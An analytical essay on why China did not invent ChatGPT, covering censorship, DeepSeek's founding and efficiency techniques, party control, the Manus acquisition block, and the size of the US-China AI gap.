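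Yaqiu Wang of the University of Chicago told ChinaFile that censorship also distorts a model's training data, and that the errors can spread to subjects unrelated to politics. If so, refusal rates understate the damage. American developers have a similar problem because they also train on Chinese text. In research reported by Fortune (2026), GPT-4o's Chinese-language answers were more favourable to Chinese leaders and institutions 84 percent of the time. Censored data is therefore partly a handicap for everyone who builds a model that works in Chinese, but companies that serve the public in China also have a duty to test and filter.

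### Inventing and following

Yuan's evidence mostly concerns the question in her headline, why China did not invent ChatGPT. It is less relevant to the separate question of whether Chinese companies could build something as good once they had seen it.

The timing weakens some of Li Yuan's explanations. OpenAI released GPT-3 in mid-2020, months before the tech crackdown began. Washington restricted AI chips less than eight weeks before ChatGPT appeared, too late to have stopped a Chinese rival. Beijing wrote its chatbot rules after ChatGPT's release. Internet censorship is much older, but WeChat and Alipay prospered under it. Of her explanations, short-term thinking fits the dates best, and Ding's account of Chinese labs supports it.

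Judging a national system by one invention is also risky. Google, Amazon and Meta had money, researchers and no Chinese censors, but none of them released a chatbot like ChatGPT before OpenAI did. The China Project attributed their caution to having other businesses and reputations to protect, which OpenAI did not have.

Others made a stronger case than Li Yuan that China could not follow. Xu Chenggang predicted that Chinese models were unlikely to "approach the level of ChatGPT" because of censorship, ChinaFile reports. Stephen Roach wrote in a column for Project Syndicate that models which thrive on the free flow of ideas left China's leaders with a dilemma. Even China's science minister, Wang Zhigang, said in March 2023 that ChatGPT would be "very difficult to catch up" with, according to The Asia Business Daily. In May 2024 Kai-Fu Lee, once the best-known optimist about Chinese AI, told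 Bloomberg that no Chinese chatbot had yet been good enough to give the country its ChatGPT moment, Fortune (2024) reported, though he was launching a rival product at the time.

Georgetown Security Studies Review's *From ChatGPT to ChatCCP* predicted instead that Chinese companies would build their own versions under party oversight, which proved the better forecast. By April 2023 The China Project counted more than 20 Chinese firms aiming to do so, many more than in the United States. Wang Huiwen, a co-founder of the delivery company Meituan, had put $50 million of his own money into one. The number of models approved for public use later grew from eight to 117, according to MERICS. By December 2025, Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025) described widespread global adoption of Chinese open-weight models in *Beyond DeepSeek*.

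Revenue targets help explain why so many companies joined in so quickly. By 2023 ChatGPT had 100 million users, so even a manager who could not have justified years of speculative research in 2019 could easily justify copying it. A focus on short-term revenue probably kept Chinese companies from inventing ChatGPT, but it was much less of an obstacle to copying it.

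## DeepSeek and whether party rule helps or hinders Chinese AI

On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek, a little-known company in Hangzhou, released R1, an open-weight model that performed about as well as the best American ones. R1 is a reasoning model, which works through a problem in written steps before answering. By the end of the month DeepSeek's app had topped the Apple and Google app stores in the United States, according to UTS's *DeepSeek’s success challenges assumptions about Chinese tech companies*, and technology shares had fallen around the world.

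DeepSeek's low costs alarmed investors. It had matched its American rivals with far fewer advanced chips, according to The New York Times' *DeepSeek震动全球,中共会控制干预它吗?* (2025), an article on whether the Communist Party would interfere with the company.

### How Liang Wenfeng built DeepSeek

Much of the saving came from techniques DeepSeek introduced in May 2024 with an earlier model, V2. The company divided V2's network into many sections and used only a few for each word, which reduced the amount of computation. V2 also kept a compressed record of the text it had already processed, which took 5 to 13 percent of the memory the usual design needed. This was a large saving in a country short of memory chips.

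DeepSeek charged one yuan, about 14 US cents, for V2 to process a million tokens (words or parts of words). That was roughly a seventieth of the price of OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, and DeepSeek still made a profit. ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu and Alibaba soon cut their own prices. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in a July 2024 interview translated by MR Online that he had started the price war by accident.

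Liang made his money in finance. He wrote his 2010 thesis at Zhejiang University on tracking algorithms for surveillance cameras, according to a Times profile, *誰是人工智能初創DeepSeek的創辦人?* (2025). He later co-founded High-Flyer, a hedge fund that used AI to trade Chinese shares. Regulators then turned against this kind of trading, and High-Flyer had to close one of its main investment products.

In April 2023 High-Flyer announced that it would "explore the essence of AGI", Fortune (2025) reported. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people at most mental tasks. High-Flyer set up and funded DeepSeek a month later. The fund still managed a reported $8 billion, so Liang could afford research without an obvious product.

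He appears to control most of DeepSeek's shares and has avoided China's state-dominated venture capital industry, according to *Flying high*, a profile in The Economist. By mid-2024 DeepSeek had raised no outside capital and, unlike the other leading Chinese AI start-ups, had built no consumer applications. Chinese observers translated by ChinaTalk said quantitative trading was, in a sense, DeepSeek's business model.

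High-Flyer had also stockpiled 10,000 Nvidia A100s by 2023, as many as OpenAI had used to train ChatGPT. DeepSeek is therefore a poor example of what a Chinese company can do without American hardware.

Many Chinese commentators nevertheless took R1 as proof that the controls were futile. Sun Chenghao, a foreign relations expert at Tsinghua University, told the Times that American sanctions had left China no choice but to develop. But Liang had called the chip restrictions a major problem. His complaint is consistent with his success, because an efficient method makes each chip more useful but still requires chips. DeepSeek also published its methods, so an American laboratory with ten times as many processors could use them.

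OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had distilled its models, in breach of its terms of service. If so, R1's cost was low partly because OpenAI had already paid for some of the work.

### A company outside the state's favour

In a 2023 column, Yuan blamed China's failure to invent ChatGPT on state control, censorship, geopolitical tension and the pursuit of quick profits. Liang's money freed DeepSeek from the pressure for quick profits but not from the others. Its chatbot had to follow the same content rules as other Chinese chatbots, and Liang could not legally buy Nvidia's best chips. DeepSeek still came close to the American companies, which suggests that the need for early revenue had held Chinese laboratories back more than censorship had. One company is weak evidence about a whole country, but this explanation fits what Jeffrey Ding had already found about revenue targets at Alibaba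 and Tencent.

DeepSeek also supports Yuan's wider case against state direction. Zhang Zhiwei of the investment firm Pinpoint Asset Management pointed out in the Economist profile that DeepSeek's achievements did not come from a government-backed institute or a state-controlled company. DeepSeek was also not one of the "six tigers", the start-ups that China's technology industry considered most promising. Officials trying to pick winners had largely overlooked it, while Zhipu, one of the six, had received a great deal of state investment.

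The state did affect DeepSeek in other ways, some of them accidental. Regulators trying to protect the stock market made quantitative trading less attractive just as Beijing was encouraging advanced AI, and the Times suggested that this pressure may have unintentionally contributed to DeepSeek's success. But most of the funds under that pressure did not become AI laboratories.

DeepSeek showed that a Chinese laboratory could succeed without the state's money, but state support has not prevented other companies from doing well. Zhipu sold shares in Hong Kong in January 2026, and by then Alibaba and Moonshot were also among China's leading developers.

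Yuan extended her 2023 argument in a February 2025 column, the month after R1's release. Xi Jinping was now courting private companies, but she still thought executives were right to fear renewed meddling.

That is a claim about trust, and interviews with executives are good evidence on that question. It is consistent with Chinese engineers being able to build excellent models. But R1 refuted Xu Chenggang's stronger prediction that censorship would keep Chinese models below ChatGPT's level.

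### What the party adds and what it costs

The case for party rule begins with education. DeepSeek's core team studied entirely in China, according to Liang, whereas many Chinese technology companies look for people trained abroad. *What DeepSeek's Success Tells Us About China's Ability to Nurture Talent* (2025), a Times article, credits heavy state investment in science and technology education with creating a large pool of talent. It also describes what graduates face afterwards, including a punishing corporate culture and a party willing to crack down on companies it considers too influential. DeepSeek escaped much of this partly by keeping a low profile, which became impossible once its app was the most popular in America. Liang had given only two media interviews before R1, according to *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng puts focus on Chinese innovation*, a Reuters report carried by Fidelity.

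The second argument that party rule helps is government funding. Defense One (2025) noted that national and provincial governments had long funded AI research, and that DeepSeek appeared to vindicate the party's strategy. It cited a claim in the state newspaper China Daily that the domestic share of components for AI development had risen from 19 to 64 percent. That figure must include many simpler parts, given how few AI chips China makes.

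MERICS sees state funding as a sign of weakness. Private investors have withdrawn, and Beijing wants banks and state-owned enterprises to replace them. Enterprises controlled by the central government put 40 percent of their investments into emerging technologies in 2024, up five percentage points from 2023. In 2025 Beijing pledged a further one trillion yuan (about €127 billion) for a fund for new industries. The reply "because of you, Chairman" circulated online after Xi asked why China had fewer unicorns, or private start-ups worth at least $1 billion.

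State investors can pay for data centres and factories, but they are less suited to backing someone like Liang in 2023, a trader with no product and no plan to earn money soon. Unlike a hedge fund owner spending his own profits, an official who loses public money on such a person may have to explain the loss to investigators, as managers of China's chip fund did in 2022.

The party's best argument may be how quickly China puts AI to use. After R1's release, Beijing encouraged local governments to introduce AI across critical infrastructure. More than 600 million Chinese people use generative AI, up about 142 percent in a year, according to The Ideas Letter's *The People's Republic of Techno-Optimists*. In a Stanford study it cites, 84 percent of Chinese respondents were excited about AI, compared with 38 percent of Americans.

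Party rule probably explains only some of this. The Ideas Letter attributes China's interest in the future largely to necessity, since property prices have collapsed, household spending is weak and the population is ageing. People who fear falling behind may adopt a tool quickly whatever their government tells them.

Political control burdens Chinese AI developers in a way that American developers do not face. DeepSeek's chatbot gave awkward answers to simple questions such as who Xi Jinping is, and researchers found that it repeated propaganda and false information. Barath Harithas of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, told the Times that excessive regulation and the duty to uphold socialist values could weaken AI's potential. His colleague Gregory Allen, a former Pentagon official, thought China's military AI probably faced no such limits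 and was held back only by its performance. If both are right, the rules hamper Chinese consumer services much more than the uses that worry Washington most.

Asialink's *Why China can't win the AI-led industrial revolution* makes a broader case against party rule, arguing that no industrial revolution has begun outside advanced democratic capitalism because such revolutions need secure property rights, enforceable contracts, freedom for talented people and sustained demand. The historical claim is doubtful, since Imperial Germany led the world in chemicals and electrical engineering before 1914 without being much of a democracy. The point about demand is stronger, because a country whose households are reluctant to spend may struggle to profit from its own inventions. Property rights are closer to Yuan's concern, because a founder who doubts he will be allowed to keep a successful company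 has less reason to build one.

### Confidence and control

Yuan's warning depends on whether Beijing's friendliness will last. Singer and Sheehan's policy history for the Carnegie Endowment (2025) offers a way to predict this. They found that Beijing tightens control when it feels technologically strong and loosens it when it feels weak. DeepSeek developed during the looser period after ChatGPT shook officials' confidence.

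R1 restored the leadership's confidence in Chinese AI. Premier Li Qiang invited Liang to a meeting with officials and academics on the day of the model's release, and state media soon claimed DeepSeek as a national asset. Matt Sheehan, one of the two Carnegie authors, told the Times that the party's core instinct was to control. As officials regained faith in Chinese AI, he said, they might find it hard to resist intervening more directly in the companies.

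The Carnegie account implies that a breakthrough brings a founder praise and invitations but also removes the government's main reason for restraint. Executives who distrusted Xi's warmth in February 2025 therefore had a reason for doing so beyond past experience. The account explains how the risk Yuan warns about could arise, which interviews alone could not do.

The pattern rests on very few swings, however, and technology was not the only thing that changed each time. In late 2022 China was behind in AI and short of economic growth, so either could explain why officials relaxed. From 2025 Chinese AI was strong but the economy was still weak, so the two explanations imply different policies, which makes the period since R1 a better test of the theory.

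The clearest case so far is Manus, a start-up that builds AI agents (programs that carry out tasks for a user). Manus moved from China to Singapore, and in December 2025 Meta announced that it would buy the company and close its Chinese operations. Beijing opened a review, arguing that Manus still relied on Chinese talent and technology, and blocked the deal in April 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that Beijing also barred two co-founders from leaving the country.

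Semafor's *What China’s biggest entrepreneurs don’t get* groups Manus with two earlier companies, Didi and Jack Ma's Ant Group, as businesses whose founders misread Beijing. But Ma got into trouble after criticising regulators at home, while the founders of Manus tried to take their company abroad. Didi, which officials forced off the New York Stock Exchange over data security, is a closer match to Manus.

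In July 2026 Beijing was also consulting companies on how to stop Western buyers from acquiring advanced technology and leading start-ups, according to a Financial Times headline listed by the Hoover Institution. That summer, Hsu wrote in *China’s AI Has a Winning Formula. America, Don’t Panic* that the authorities had reportedly met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai (Zhipu's international brand) to discuss limiting foreign access to some Chinese models. Hsu thought China's habit of giving away its best models was always going to be temporary.

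Within China, the evidence is more mixed. The New York Times' *Move Fast, but Obey the Rules* (2026) described a government that wanted companies to lead the world while obeying increasingly complex regulations. But domestic funding for Chinese AI start-ups reportedly tripled in the first quarter of 2026, and days after blocking the Manus sale, officials insisted that foreign investment was still welcome. This does not look like a repeat of the tech crackdown, when the government attacked the size and independence of companies operating inside China.

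Singer and Sheehan's prediction has come partly true. Confidence did lead Beijing to intervene more, but mainly to keep people, companies and technology in China. The weak economy gives it a reason not to interfere with domestic growth.

Even this narrower control can frighten founders. The Information reported that the Manus investigation had led some start-ups to consider leaving China or moving part of their work to Singapore. The co-founder of a new company in Shenzhen said that every AI founder he knew was watching the case. Other founders were happy to stay and raise money from Chinese and other Asian investors. Those most tempted to leave wanted foreign customers and American capital, and they now have a reason to go before they build anything Beijing would want to keep. The fear Yuan described in 2025 persists, though it is now strongest among entrepreneurs with ambitions abroad.

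### How far behind Chinese models are

Analysts usually measure the gap between American and Chinese models by how many months a Chinese model takes to match the best American model's results on a set of tests. Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with President Trump, said the usual estimate used to be about seven months, according to the Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up*. DeepSeek's researchers put the gap at three to six months in October 2026.

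Two assessments from earlier in 2026 put Chinese AI close behind American AI. The Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* reported that DeepSeek's V4 model, released in April, trailed its American competitors on benchmarks. In July, The New York Times' *Why Silicon Valley Can't Stop Looking Over Its Shoulder at China* described Chinese AI as nearly as good as the leading American technology but called the contest America's to lose.

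How much a six-month lag matters depends on how fast the leaders are moving. If models improve twice as quickly as before, a company that is still six months behind is twice as far behind in ability. The estimates also compare only released models, so they miss anything a laboratory keeps for its own use. A developer that distils American models can follow closely without being able to take the lead.

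The gap hardly matters to many customers. The Council on Foreign Relations suggested that DeepSeek might not need the best model to change the geopolitics of AI. A hospital or a provincial office that wants to summarise documents may prefer a cheap model it can download and run itself. Sheehan noted that DeepSeek's low cost and openness supported Beijing's message that developing countries could look to China for AI. The reported talks about limiting foreign access would put that advantage at risk.

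### Whether it is a race

Chan (2026), a China specialist at Brookings, told a House committee in April that the United States and China have different goals for AI. Chinese policymakers, he said, want AI to be a general-purpose technology that improves many industries and services, which is the aim of programmes such as "AI Plus", and are not trying to achieve AGI. In May he told the Times that these different goals made it hard to call the contest a race, according to New Savanna's *America and China have different attitudes about and approaches to AI* (2026). If he is right, counting the months between American and Chinese models wrongly assumes that the two countries share a goal.

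Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* contrasts this with an American obsession with reaching AGI, on which companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars. According to a summary of another Brookings discussion, the United States leads in software and the most sophisticated agents, while China leads in physical AI, which controls machines such as robots.

Chan's description fits Chinese officials better than it fits Chinese laboratories. High-Flyer founded DeepSeek to pursue AGI. In January 2026 Tsinghua University and Zhipu held AGI-Next, a summit on frontier AI in Beijing, with speakers from Zhipu, Moonshot, Alibaba and Tencent (ChinaTalk, *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026*, 2026). A government can care mainly about using AI in factories and hospitals while its best-known companies compete directly with OpenAI, and it can change its mind if one of them succeeds.

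The choice of word affects American policy. In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, Graylin traces Washington's strategy to the belief that whoever reaches AGI first will gain a permanent advantage, so the only rational course is to go as fast as possible and deny China chips. He accepts that the competition is real but thinks this account is incomplete. In *How China Thinks About AI*, Thompson (2026) describes a related argument he often hears about safety: America should slow down, but it cannot unless China does, and China will not. Thompson found that people who relied on this last claim, about China's intentions, often admitted they were not experts on China.

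The objection also applies to Yuan's 2023 question. She measured China against an American invention, and by that standard China was late. If Beijing mainly wants AI in ordinary use across the economy, being second matters much less. Beijing would still need private companies to turn models into products that people will pay for, and in February 2025 Yuan doubted the confidence of those companies' founders.
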